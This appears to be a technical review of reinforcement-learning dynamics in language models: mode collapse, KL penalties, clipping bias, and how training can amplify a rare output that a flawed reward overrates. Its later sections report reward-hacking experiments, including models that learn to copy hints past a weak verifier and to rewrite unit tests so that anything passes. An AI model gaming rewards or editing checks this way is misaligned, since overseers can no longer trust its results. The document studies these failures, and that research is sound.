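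Early luck is a serious risk when hacks are a sizeable minority of the early successes, but a small one when they are very rare. In the numerical case, a run that draws one output at a time draws the hack before the faithful solution 20% of the time. If the first success largely decided the outcome, about a fifth of the runs would go wrong. In the example with Good and Bad, where Good is initially 500 times as likely, the run would draw Bad first only 0.2% of the time. The policy is more likely to draw a very rare hack late, after it has stopped gaining from the faithful solution.

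### Drift when the reward carries no information

Sampled updates differ from the exact gradient because of the random draws, and popular training methods also modify the updates in ways that can bias them. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues isolated this bias in *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025) by assigning rewards at random. All policies are then equally good, so the true gradient is zero and performance averaged over runs should stay flat.

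*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that training with GRPO on random rewards raised a mathematics model's score on a standard test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Oertell and colleagues responded to this surprising result by training the same model, Qwen2.5 Math 7B, with four methods. Under random rewards, performance stayed flat with RLOO and with REBEL, which can be seen as a generalisation of the natural policy gradient. Performance changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, and GRPO improved the model under one random seed but made it worse under another.

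They then ran a test without language, using a bandit with two options of equal average reward. GRPO favoured whichever option was already more likely under the starting policy. REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, did not have this bias.

If the rewards are independent of the outputs, dividing by the standard deviation can't explain the bias, because every member of a group has the same expected advantage, and the advantages sum to zero, so each expected advantage is zero. Clipping is the more likely cause. PPO and GRPO often take several steps on one batch, and clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond a fixed multiple of its old value, such as 1.2. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012, but one that starts at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. The limit therefore restricts increases for rare tokens but not for common ones. Shao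 and colleagues attribute the gain to this bias, which can amplify habits that the model acquired before reinforcement learning.

Later work supports part of that account. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that training on random rewards with equal upper and lower clipping limits reduced the variety of outputs in three model families, for several distributions of the rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also reports that clipping makes outputs more predictable, but concludes that it provides no meaningful learning signal. It also points to evidence that the test problems had leaked into the original model's training data, so memorised answers may explain part of the gain.

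For a rare bad output, clipping works against group normalisation because it slows the growth of rare tokens within a batch and favours outputs that are already common. Drift toward common outputs can cause mode collapse even when the reward has no errors, but it would ordinarily lead to Good or Middling rather than Bad.

### Committing too early

Older work on bandits asked whether sampling can trap a policy on an option that is not the best. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy. With separate logits, drawing output $a$ moves its logit by the step size times

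$$\frac{r(a) - b}{\pi(a)}$$

where the baseline $b$ is a number that the method subtracts from every reward. If the baseline is low, almost any output that the policy draws becomes more likely, even a poor one. The policy then draws it again, and the cycle can continue until the alternatives have all but vanished. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. In a bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, they ran 100 simulations at each of three step sizes. The policy settled on the worse option in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, and larger steps made this more common.

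Their other bandit has three outputs with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the best output starts at a probability of 0.6%. Some of the 15 runs with the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates settled on the output worth 0.7, while all 15 runs with the usual baseline, the policy's average reward, reached the best output. The variance of the updates therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a run gets stuck.

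"Best" here means best according to the reward used in training. If the output worth 1 is Bad and the output worth 0.7 is Good, the runs that got stuck ended on Good. Chung and colleagues prove that giving every option a large enough chance of being sampled in each round prevents premature commitment. With a flawed reward, doing this would ensure that the policy found Bad.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a general condition in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. A method's committal rate for an output $a$ measures how quickly the probability of all other outputs shrinks if a run draws $a$ forever. It is the largest $\alpha$ for which that probability shrinks at least as fast as $1/t^\alpha$ after $t$ draws. If the rate is above 1 for any inferior output, the run can get trapped.

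The threshold of 1 comes from multiplying probabilities. If the chance of drawing $a$ at step $t$ is $1 - 1/t$, the chance of drawing it at every step from 2 to $T$ is $1/T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. If the chance is $1 - 1/t^2$, the product goes to one half, so half of all runs never draw anything else. The natural policy gradient converges much faster than the plain softmax policy gradient when the gradients are exact, but sampling reverses this ranking because the natural gradient has an infinite committal rate and the softmax gradient has a rate of 1.

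Mei and colleagues assume a single prompt, separate logits, one best output, and positive rewards observed without noise. They suggest that their theory explains why PPO depends so much on the random seed, since PPO descends from the natural policy gradient, but they do not analyse PPO. The theory also does not show that GRPO gets trapped in this way. If all 16 outputs are the same and receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. Repeating an output therefore does not make it more likely, though a different output may still take far longer to appear than any real run lasts.

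Later proofs removed several of these conditions for the plain softmax policy gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that the policy converges to the best option with probability 1 for small enough constant steps, even with noisy rewards. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this to any constant step size, provided no two options have the same average reward. The theorem implies that if the learned reward rates Bad highest and there is no KL penalty, the policy converges to Bad in practically every run, given unlimited time.

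The simulations in *Small steps no more* show that large step sizes can leave a run far from the best option for a long time. With four options that started out equally likely, all ten runs converged quickly at step sizes of 1 and 10. After a million steps, one run in ten was still far from the best option at a step size of 100, and three in ten at 1,000. At least one run at a step size of 100 stayed on a poor option for a long time and then recovered, so a run that is still stuck after a million steps may recover later.

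### Variation between runs

These simulations show that a single training run is weak evidence about a rare bad output. If 1% of runs end in the hack, a researcher would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Developers of large models can't repeat training that many times. Mei and colleagues recommend launching several runs and keeping the best one. This works when the reward is right, but if the developer chooses by learned reward, the method selects a run that found Bad.

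Average results may be easier to predict. *Beam Model Technical Report* uses an equation in which reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation of rewards within a group. With one constant fitted on a single run, the equation predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The equation assumes that progress stops at the best reward the model can find in a fixed number of attempts, so it suits behaviours common enough to appear in those attempts. An output that appears in only a few runs would hardly affect the correlation.

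Geodesic lists several things its model leaves out, including larger numbers of outputs, other ways of representing the policy, and training on more than one task. The number of outputs matters because a language model's hacks may be spread over a million texts, so a run could draw a hack in every batch without ever drawing the same one twice. With separate logits, each draw would reinforce only a text that the model will probably never write again, whereas with shared parameters it could reinforce all the hacks.

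The simulation's single task combines tasks that the model can solve with tasks that it can't, and the faithful solution's 0.8 is an average over both. Under a pass-or-fail check, the hack ties with honest attempts on the solvable 80% and gains nothing there. On the other 20%, honest attempts all fail, so a single hack in a group of 16 gets the full advantage of √15. The model would therefore learn the hack mostly on tasks that are too hard for it.

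## Loss of variety when no output is overrated

A policy can lose most of its variety even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Suppose someone asks for a cat's name. The starting policy answers "Milo" 30% of the time and "Luna" 20%, and its other replies are off-topic. Both names deserve a reward of 1 and get it, and off-topic replies get 0. Training can still produce a model that hardly ever suggests Luna, even though both names earn the same reward.

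### Two outputs with equal rewards

With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps Milo and Luna at their starting odds of 3 to 2, however weak the penalty is. As the penalty's weight $\beta$ approaches zero, this policy approaches 60% Milo and 40% Luna.

With no penalty at all, every mixture of the two names is optimal, so the path of training decides between them. Both names have the advantage $1 - \bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward, so under gradient flow with separate logits

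$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(\text{Milo})}{\pi(\text{Luna})} = \big[\pi(\text{Milo}) - \pi(\text{Luna})\big]\,(1-\bar r)$$

Geodesic gives a short proof that this ratio always rises. The factor $1-\bar r$ is positive as long as some off-topic replies remain, and the bracket is positive at the start. If Luna caught up, there would be a first moment when the two names were equally likely. But Milo would have been ahead until then, so the ratio would have been rising from 1.5 and could not have reached 1. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) had already proved the result in a different way. The result requires at least one worse output, because if every output earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and no logit would move.

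The equations in this example have an exact solution because $e^{-s(\text{Luna})} - e^{-s(\text{Milo})}$, where $s$ is the logit, stays constant. Luna's logit therefore levels off while Milo's keeps rising.

| Average reward | Odds of Milo against Luna | Probability of Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (start) | 1.5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 12.8 | 7% |

Luna becomes more common at first, because both names gain probability as off-topic replies disappear. Most of the loss of variety comes late, when there is almost no reward left to gain, and Luna's probability tends to zero. A developer who stopped training at an average reward of 0.9 would keep most of the variety.

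A tie in learned reward is worse for an output that starts out rare. If the learned reward scored Bad at 0.8, the same as Good, the best penalised policy would leave Bad's odds against Good at 1 in 500. Unpenalised gradient flow would cut them to about 1 in 5,000 by the time Middling had fallen to 1%. So with separate logits and exact gradients, the policy collapses onto a rare bad output only if the learned reward scores it above the others. Shared features or luck in early sampling can still raise a tied output's probability.

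Sampling usually puts the rarer answer at a further disadvantage. *F-GRPO* analyses groups that contain both right and wrong answers but miss a rare right one. Suppose a common right answer has a probability of 45%, a rare right answer 5%, and a wrong answer 50%. The chance of drawing such a group is 45% with two samples, 72% with five and 19% with 32. It is lower for very small groups because they often contain only right or only wrong answers, and for large groups because they usually include the rare answer. When each answer has its own logit, a group that misses the rare answer reinforces only the common one. Once the common answer is more likely than the wrong one, this lowers the rare answer's probability, even though the total probability of being right goes up.

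Imitation lacks this built-in bias. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) compares the plain policy gradient with training on a fixed set of correct answers, in a bandit with two equally rewarded actions. The policy gradient scales each action's update by that action's probability, while training on a fixed dataset does not. If the dataset contained Milo and Luna equally often, imitation would move the policy toward equal shares.

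### Ties that hide a difference

Two outputs can earn the same reward and still differ in a way that matters. Geodesic simulates a model with three possible motivations: an ineffective one that usually fails, an aligned one that usually succeeds everywhere, and a misaligned one that does as well as the aligned one on the training tasks but fails elsewhere. Since the aligned and misaligned motivations earn the same reward in training, whichever is more common at the start increases its lead over the other. Runs from different starting mixtures had indistinguishable success rates in training, but only the run that began with more aligned than misaligned motivation did well on other tasks.

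Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model with a comparable structure by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on a mixture of two characters, Alice and Bob, who answered multiple-choice questions. Alice answered correctly on prompts labelled A and refused on those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. Before reinforcement learning, the model used each name about half the time. After training on A alone, it almost always used Alice's. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were the same. This experiment confirms that training can select among whole patterns of behaviour, but it doesn't test the result on ties, because Bob refused on A and so received no reward there.

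The tie result is reassuring about a bad motivation that starts out rare, as long as it earns no more reward than the good one. If it earns slightly more, the protection is only temporary, as it is for Good against Bad.

### Collapse as the best solution

Papers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, as is often claimed. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that it does, after proving that the best policy under this penalty gives a nonzero probability to every output that the starting policy could produce. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They want every high-reward output to have a high probability, and a nonzero probability can be negligible.

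They give two common situations in which the best policy lacks variety. If two outputs start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a penalty of $\beta$ = 0.001 makes the better one $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) times as likely, so even a trivial difference in quality effectively eliminates the other. If the rewards are equal, as they are for two correct answers under a pass-or-fail check, an answer that starts out a thousand times rarer than the other stays that much rarer.

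GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula on a policy over 100 tokens. In one test, the two best tokens had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and probabilities of about 1.7% and 0.26% under the reference policy, which the penalty measures distance from. The formula predicts that the preference between them should flip at $\beta$ = 0.132, and in training it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10. In another test, with equal rewards, the trained policy never favoured the token that was rarer under the reference policy. But the trained policy began with all 100 tokens equally likely, so it could easily find them all. RLHF normally starts from the reference policy, so an output that is rare under that policy is also hard to sample.

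They also asked a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and rewarded either number equally. Most runs learned to earn nearly the full reward. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. This goes further than the end-point theory predicts, because a policy that kept the original odds would still produce 2 unless the original model almost never did. It seems more likely that the collapse came from the likelier output's growing lead, together with sampling noise, which would also explain the runs that did not end on 1.

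### Penalties and rewards that spread probability

The usual penalty is the "reverse" KL divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which researchers often describe as mode-seeking. The forward divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, has a reputation for covering every mode. GX-Chen and colleagues trace this intuition to cases where the fitted distribution is too simple for its target, such as one bell curve fitted to two humps. A flexible policy can match a target with several modes under either divergence. What matters more is the target itself, and with a forward penalty the best policy is

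$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Equally rewarded outputs keep their starting odds here too.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) is more optimistic about changing the penalty and calls the choice a neglected key to preserving variety. But the forward penalty is a bad choice for dealing with a rare bad output. In the example with Good, Middling and Bad, the best policy at $\beta$ = 0.1 returns Bad 1.4% of the time under the reverse penalty and 65% of the time under the forward one. The forward figure would still be 65% if Bad started with a probability of one in a trillion, because the forward divergence penalises the policy for abandoning outputs that used to be common but barely penalises it for adopting one that used to be rare.

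GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold $\tau$ for a good output and leaves lower rewards alone. Among the good outputs in a batch, it picks the one with the highest probability under the reference policy as an anchor $z$. Every good output $y$ then gets the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_0(z) - \log \pi_0(y)\big)$$

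The penalty favors common outputs, and the bonus for rarity exactly cancels this effect, so the best policy gives every good output the same probability. In the task with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA resulted in policies that produced both numbers about equally often.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts against a learned reward. A separate reward model, not used in training, scored MARA's answers at 1.45 with the reverse penalty and 1.60 with the forward one, against about 1.3 for GRPO and RLOO. Ten samples contained 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds of answer with MARA and about 3.9 without it. This gain is small relative to the standard error of about 0.25, and a measure based on the meaning of the answers showed no improvement.

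With a threshold of 0.7, MARA treats both Good and Bad as good outputs and uses Good as the anchor. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the best policy then returns each of them about 49% of the time, so the average ground-truth reward falls from 0.96 under the ordinary penalty to about 0.5. Any score above 0.7 would give Bad the same share, even if it weren't the highest. At $\beta$ = 0.02, the ordinary best policy returns Bad 98% of the time, and MARA halves that. So MARA limits the damage if the ordinary best policy would mostly return Bad anyway, but greatly increases it if the penalty was keeping Bad rare. If the reward model overrated a million rare outputs, the best policy under MARA would return each of them as often as Good.

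MARA can only raise the reward of outputs that the policy samples, so a run that never draws Bad is unaffected. Once a run draws Bad, the bonus is 0.62 at $\beta$ = 0.1, which is three times the amount by which Bad's learned reward exceeds Good's.

*SAGE* aims to increase variety while keeping the model anchored to a reference policy. It warns that removing the KL penalty can let a model exploit flaws in the reward, so it instead reshapes the reference policy to encourage less common lines of reasoning where the model is uncertain. Which rare outputs it encourages therefore depends on the model's uncertainty as well as on the reward.

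### Dividing the reward by frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu, places the cause in the objective itself. Expected reward weights each output by its probability, so a common output contributes more to the update than an equally good rare one. Their main theorem, for any two outputs $i$ and $j$, is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi(j)} = \pi(i)\,A(i) - \pi(j)\,A(j)$$

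where $A$ is the advantage. The equation for Milo and Luna is the special case in which the advantages are equal. The paper's abstract instead describes the log ratio as changing linearly with the difference in rewards, which is what the natural policy gradient would give. That method would leave the odds between tied outputs unchanged, so the drift toward the commoner output depends on how the training method turns reward into changes of the logits, as well as on the objective.

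The theorem assumes separate logits, exact gradients and an objective that contains only expected reward. Adding a KL penalty or a bonus for variety changes the equation, so the theorem doesn't support Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable whatever the method of exploration or regularisation. An output's advantage also shrinks as it takes over, so a lead in probability times advantage isn't the point of no return they argue it is. This is why Bad can eventually overtake Good in the three-output example. When rewards are tied, the more common output does win, but more and more slowly.

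An experiment on a grid isolated the effect of frequency by giving two destinations the same reward but making one reachable by 35 routes and the other by only seven. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but later went to the one with 35 routes nearly 100% of the time, even with a bonus for variety.

The proposed correction is inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the current probability of that outcome. Under gradient flow, the speed of an output's logit becomes

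$$r(i) - \pi(i)\sum_k r(k)$$

If the rewards are nonnegative and at least one is positive, the policy converges to giving each output a probability proportional to its reward. Milo and Luna each end with probability one half, and the probability of off-topic replies goes to zero.

The researchers combined the correction with GRPO and trained the language model Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with many valid solutions. The share of valid solutions that the trained model could produce rose from 16% to 44% when it inferred causal graphs, from 32% to 90% when it reconstructed three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% when it wrote logical formulas. A chemical model also found more high-scoring molecules. A program recognised every valid solution to the puzzles, so finding an unusual one was always good.

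With a flawed reward, the same correction removes the protection that rarity gives. The learned rewards of Good, Middling and Bad add up to 2.3, so the policy ends with 35% Good, 22% Middling and 43% Bad, and an average ground-truth reward of 0.46. Bad's starting probability doesn't change this end point and has surprisingly little effect on the time needed to reach it. At the start, Bad's logit rises nearly 3,000 times as fast as under the ordinary policy gradient, and Bad overtakes Good after about six units of time instead of 310,000. If Bad started at a probability of one in a trillion, it would still overtake Good after only about 20 units.

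Those figures assume that training can divide by an output's exact probability even if it has never sampled that output. The practical version estimates each probability from the outcome's frequency in a group. If a group of 16 contains one Bad, eight Goods and seven Middlings, the scaled rewards are 16, 1.6 and 1.1. GRPO then gives Bad an advantage of about 3.9 instead of 1.9, and gives Good a slightly negative one. One draw therefore reinforces Bad about twice as strongly, but training still has to sample it first. Sinha and colleagues recommend a lower limit on the estimated probability, mainly to keep training stable, and this also limits the bonus. Estimating frequencies is harder for open-ended text, because all 16 answers usually differ and the method needs a rule for which ones count as the same outcome.

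### Limiting what one reward can reinforce

The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, by Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn (2023), raises a more basic problem. A policy gradient method can keep reinforcing the same output for the same reward indefinitely. In Turner's example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. Neither reward is wrong, and someone might reasonably want both words to remain common.

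In the example, "wedding" has a reward of 1 and "party" a reward of 0.5. The advantage of each draw is its reward minus a running estimate of the policy's value, which starts at 0 and is then set to the most recent reward. The policy starts at 50% each. It first draws "wedding", whose advantage of 1 raises the probability of "wedding" to 73%. It then draws "party", whose advantage is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and "wedding" rises to 82%. Another "party" has an advantage of zero and leaves the estimate at 0.5, so the next "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5 and its probability reaches 88%. The probability of "wedding" can keep rising this way forever, although the first two draws already showed both rewards.

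Turner's alternative, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), subtracts a prediction for the particular output that the policy chose:

$$\text{usual: } r(y) - V \qquad\qquad \text{ACTDE: } r(y) - Q(y)$$

Here $V$ is the estimated value of the policy as a whole and $Q(y)$ is the estimated reward of output $y$. After the policy outputs "wedding" once, $Q$ for that output matches the true reward of 1, so later weddings produce no update. The policy settles at about 62% "wedding" and 38% "party". In this simple case each output's reward is added once to its starting logit, which gives the same result as the best penalised policy with $\beta$ = 1. Outputs with equal rewards therefore keep their starting odds relative to each other.

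ACTDE treats a rare bad output quite differently from the two remedies that reward rarity. With the learned rewards in the three-output example, it would raise Bad only from 0.10% to 0.14%. But the result depends on the scale of the rewards, and a finite amount of reinforcement can still cause total collapse. If a developer multiplied all the rewards by 50, the policy would settle at the ordinary penalised optimum for $\beta$ = 0.02, with Bad at 98%. The post's own extreme example has a reward of 10 for eating pizza and 100 for "wireheading", meaning direct control of the reward signal. The post gives a final probability of 99.98% for wireheading, but adding the rewards to the logits would leave pizza with a probability below $10^{-39}$.

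One reader disputed the diagnosis, arguing that the oscillation comes from the crude value estimate, since a correctly calculated advantage doesn't oscillate, and that collapse comes from insufficient exploration. Turner replied that the oscillation does drive collapse in his example and that ACTDE converges with the same crude estimate. Both points are correct, but exact gradients also drive "wedding" toward 100%, without oscillation, because its reward is higher. ACTDE prevents this by no longer maximising expected reward. Another reader asked whether preventing collapse is always desirable, since in a choice between saving a life and committing murder, everyone wants total collapse onto one option.

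The results with a neural network were mixed. Einhorn trained a very small transformer on a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, where the best strategy was to alternate between cooperation and defection. PPO immediately learned to alternate. ACTDE kept a mixed strategy, as predicted, but its results were inconsistent across trials. The policy first alternated with high probability, then drifted toward choosing at random over as many as 10,000 rounds of training. The post tentatively suggested that the policy was becoming uniform, which would mean that the method preserved variety by losing what the policy had learned from the reward. A planned test on text adventures produced no comparison because the language models could not learn to play.

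### The model that kept answering 97

When people asked text-davinci-002 for a random number, it kept choosing 97. Observers first blamed RLHF, but OpenAI had instead trained this model to imitate highly rated samples. Turner later added a footnote to his post saying that he now held RLHF less responsible for such behaviour, though he still thought the theory held under its assumptions.

Some commenters tried to defend the original explanation by arguing that imitating highly rated outputs amounts to a step of reinforcement learning. Imitating samples selected by rating does raise the probability of well-rated outputs. But if raters approve every number equally, the selected samples contain the numbers in their original proportions, apart from sampling noise, so fitting those samples exactly would not create a preference for 97. That would require the raters to prefer 97 or the model to fit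 the data badly.

A bad fit is plausible, since OpenAI reported continuing some fine-tuning after the model had begun to overfit, because its test scores were still improving. Repeated training on a small sample can make a model much more likely to output a number that was overrepresented by chance, even without reinforcement learning.

Other commenters suspected that training had concentrated probability on the starting model's most likely answer, an effect now often called sharpening. The effect can be large when there are many possible answers. Suppose 97 starts at 5% and the other 99 numbers share the rest equally. Squaring every probability and rescaling raises 97 to about 22%, and taking the fourth power instead raises it to 88%. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (2026) treats moderate sharpening as useful because it makes a model more reliable when its most likely answers are good.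 The paper uses "over-sharpening" only for the point at which valid alternatives disappear.

Sharpening fits the preference for 97 well, but several kinds of training can cause sharpening. The experiment with 1 and 2 shows that reinforcement learning alone can cause it, and text-davinci-002 suggests that it can also happen without reinforcement learning. To identify the cause in a particular model, a researcher would need the probability of each number before and after every stage of training, which outside observers of text-davinci-002 did not have.

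## Experiments with language models

With a real language model, researchers can't look up which output the reward overrates most or how rare that output was before training. Instead, they plant a flaw whose effect is easy to count, or train on one reward model and judge the result with a stronger one.

### Planted flaws

The forum post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* describes a test on GPT2-small, an early and very small language model. A classifier scored how positive each text sounded, usually between −0.5 and 0.5, but any text containing the word "Nietzsche" got 1.0. The author trained 50 models with ordinary PPO and 50 with a modified version. The word appeared in 85% of the ordinary models' texts and 26% of the modified models' texts.

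The modified method checks the model's most likely next token at each step. If that token's advantage is far above what sampled tokens usually get, the update makes the token less likely. Rewards with this method stayed below 0.5 for most of training but rose above it near the end, so the method may have delayed the exploit more than it prevented it. It also can't act against a rare token, because it only checks the most likely one.

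Every run began from the prompt "Of the existential philosophers," after which Nietzsche is an obvious name to write, so the models didn't have to discover anything unusual. The word also did no measurable harm, since the two groups of models scored about the same on the plain classifier, without the bonus, even though one group used the word over three times as often. The experiment shows that training exploits an error in the reward, but not that this lowers the ground-truth reward. In a variant where every further "Nietzsche" added another 1.0, the models ended up repeating the word incessantly, much like the run by Kwa and colleagues that filled its text with "the".

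Verifier errors did cause harm in the digit task of *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. The language model Qwen2-0.5B had to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and wrong digits before them, so a model that copied the hint passed the check and failed the task. Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% responses that the verifier rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of all responses were correct, so about 98% of the accepted responses were hacks.

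This result would be strange if each response had a separate logit, because correct responses and hacks earned the same reward and were equally common in the demonstrations, so neither should have started out more likely. Perhaps the small model learned to copy more easily than it learned the replacement rules, so hacks were already more likely when reinforcement learning began. Or copying may have spread faster during reinforcement learning because it works the same way on every prompt, while the correct digits differ. The published averages over five runs fit either explanation.

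One of the bandit experiments in the same paper varied the share of accepted responses that were hacks at the start of training. At 50%, correctness fell throughout the recorded training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 10% it rose along with the reward. So the starting share of hacks can determine whether training on a flawed check improves or reduces correctness.

A behaviour that makes up 10% of accepted responses is a hundred times as common as Bad. The experiments with planted flaws show that PPO and GRPO amplify an overrated behaviour that the policy already shows often, which hardly anyone doubted. They provide little evidence about whether training finds a behaviour that the policy has almost never sampled.

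### Learned rewards judged by a stronger model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, studies errors that reward models make on their own, rather than flaws that researchers plant and so know to look for. Its synthetic set-up, which many later papers copied, replaces the human judges with a "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the comparisons, a second reward model learns from them, and a policy is trained on the learned reward. The gold model then scores the policy. With enough optimisation, the gold score fell while the learned reward kept rising.

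That curve became the usual picture of reward hacking in RLHF, but an average score can't show whether a rare output caused the fall.

Razin and colleagues used this kind of set-up to study which properties of a reward model predict how well training goes. They trained the language model Pythia-2.8B with RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. They fitted five reward models on different data mixtures, ranging from only comparisons of the policy's own outputs to only comparisons from the dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate but nearly flat reward by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. The table shows three of the five mixtures. Reward variance measures how much the rewards for the starting policy's outputs vary on a single prompt.

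| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted only on the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted only on the dataset's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

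After one pass through the prompts, the gain in ground-truth reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. In the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward beat training on the ground truth. Razin and colleagues also prove a theorem that fits this result: when the reward varies little across the policy's outputs, training is slow, however accurate the reward is. The correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one that the team built to be accurate but to make training slow, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

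High reward variance is not a sign of a rare bad output. In the three-output example, the variance of the learned reward under the starting policy is about 0.023, and Bad contributes roughly half a percent of it, so correcting Bad's score to 0 would barely change the variance. Both measures in the table describe already-sampled outputs and predict the early part of a run.

Razin and colleagues note, however, that the ground-truth reward levels off sooner when training uses a learned reward, and may then fall. The reward models most prone to this were accurate on the dataset's outputs but inaccurate on the policy's own. This suggests that ordinary mistakes about common outputs were the main cause, at least in runs of six passes. In another comparison, of four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest gains in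 its own reward, but these did not carry over to the ground-truth reward.

### Weighting errors by probability

If errors on improbable outputs hardly matter, a test of reward models should better predict training gains when it gives those errors less weight. To check this, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per pairing, and measured how much the reward rose, again using ArmoRM as the ground truth. They then checked which measure of reward model accuracy best predicted the gain.

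One of Shang and colleagues' measures does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the reward model scored the worse output below the policy's average, because such outputs rarely gain probability. This measure usually predicted the gains better than plain accuracy did. Another measure weights each comparison based on how likely its outputs are under the starting language model, but this did not consistently improve the predictions. Every measure's correlation with the gain was below 0.4, and some were negative. Shang and colleagues conclude that errors on improbable outputs are not a main reason why accuracy predicts the gains so poorly.

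This result is little evidence against the claim that rare errors are harmless. If the claim were true, removing rare errors from the count should have sharpened the prediction, but the weights hardly measure rarity. They use the average probability per token, to avoid penalising long texts. If two 100-token answers have average token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the first is about five billion times as likely as the second, but its weight is only 1.25 times as large.

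The comparisons also come from a fixed dataset of answers. A reward model could rank all of them correctly and still give its highest score to a text outside the dataset. If ArmoRM also overrated that text, the ground-truth score wouldn't reveal the problem, even after training had led the language model to produce it. So the experiment provides little evidence for or against the claim. Shang and colleagues' theorem that errors on improbable outputs barely change the path of training covers only a limited time, and the probability that it allows those outputs to have shrinks exponentially as that time grows.

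In another experiment, which bears more directly on rarity, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two formatting constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When the starting model satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could leave it satisfying only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both.

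This is similar to how Good delays Bad. A common output with a decent reward gains probability first, and a rarer output with a higher reward gains it later. Here, the researchers wanted the rarer output. The effect occurs usually but not always. On some pairs of constraints, the model learned both quickly with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

### Runs that begin with few hacks

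Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, came much closer to testing a rare bad output. Their model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that anything passes. The training reward depends on the test as the model leaves it. A separate check, never used in training, establishes whether the arithmetic is right.

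The team first trained eight off-the-shelf models directly with GRPO. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle instead.

Next, they fine-tuned models on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the team kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 190 of those (1.2%) were hacks that o4-mini had produced without being asked to. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. Within 100 steps, several had begun hacking, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hack rate of 96%.

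Khalifa and colleagues then removed the hacks from the demonstrations and ran the same reinforcement learning on the same model, with the same loophole in the reward. Hacking stayed near zero for the whole run, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than in any other condition. The two runs differed by only some 190 examples. This is good evidence that a low enough starting probability of hacking can prevent it during a run of ordinary length, and that including hacks in about 1% of the demonstrations is enough to remove that protection.

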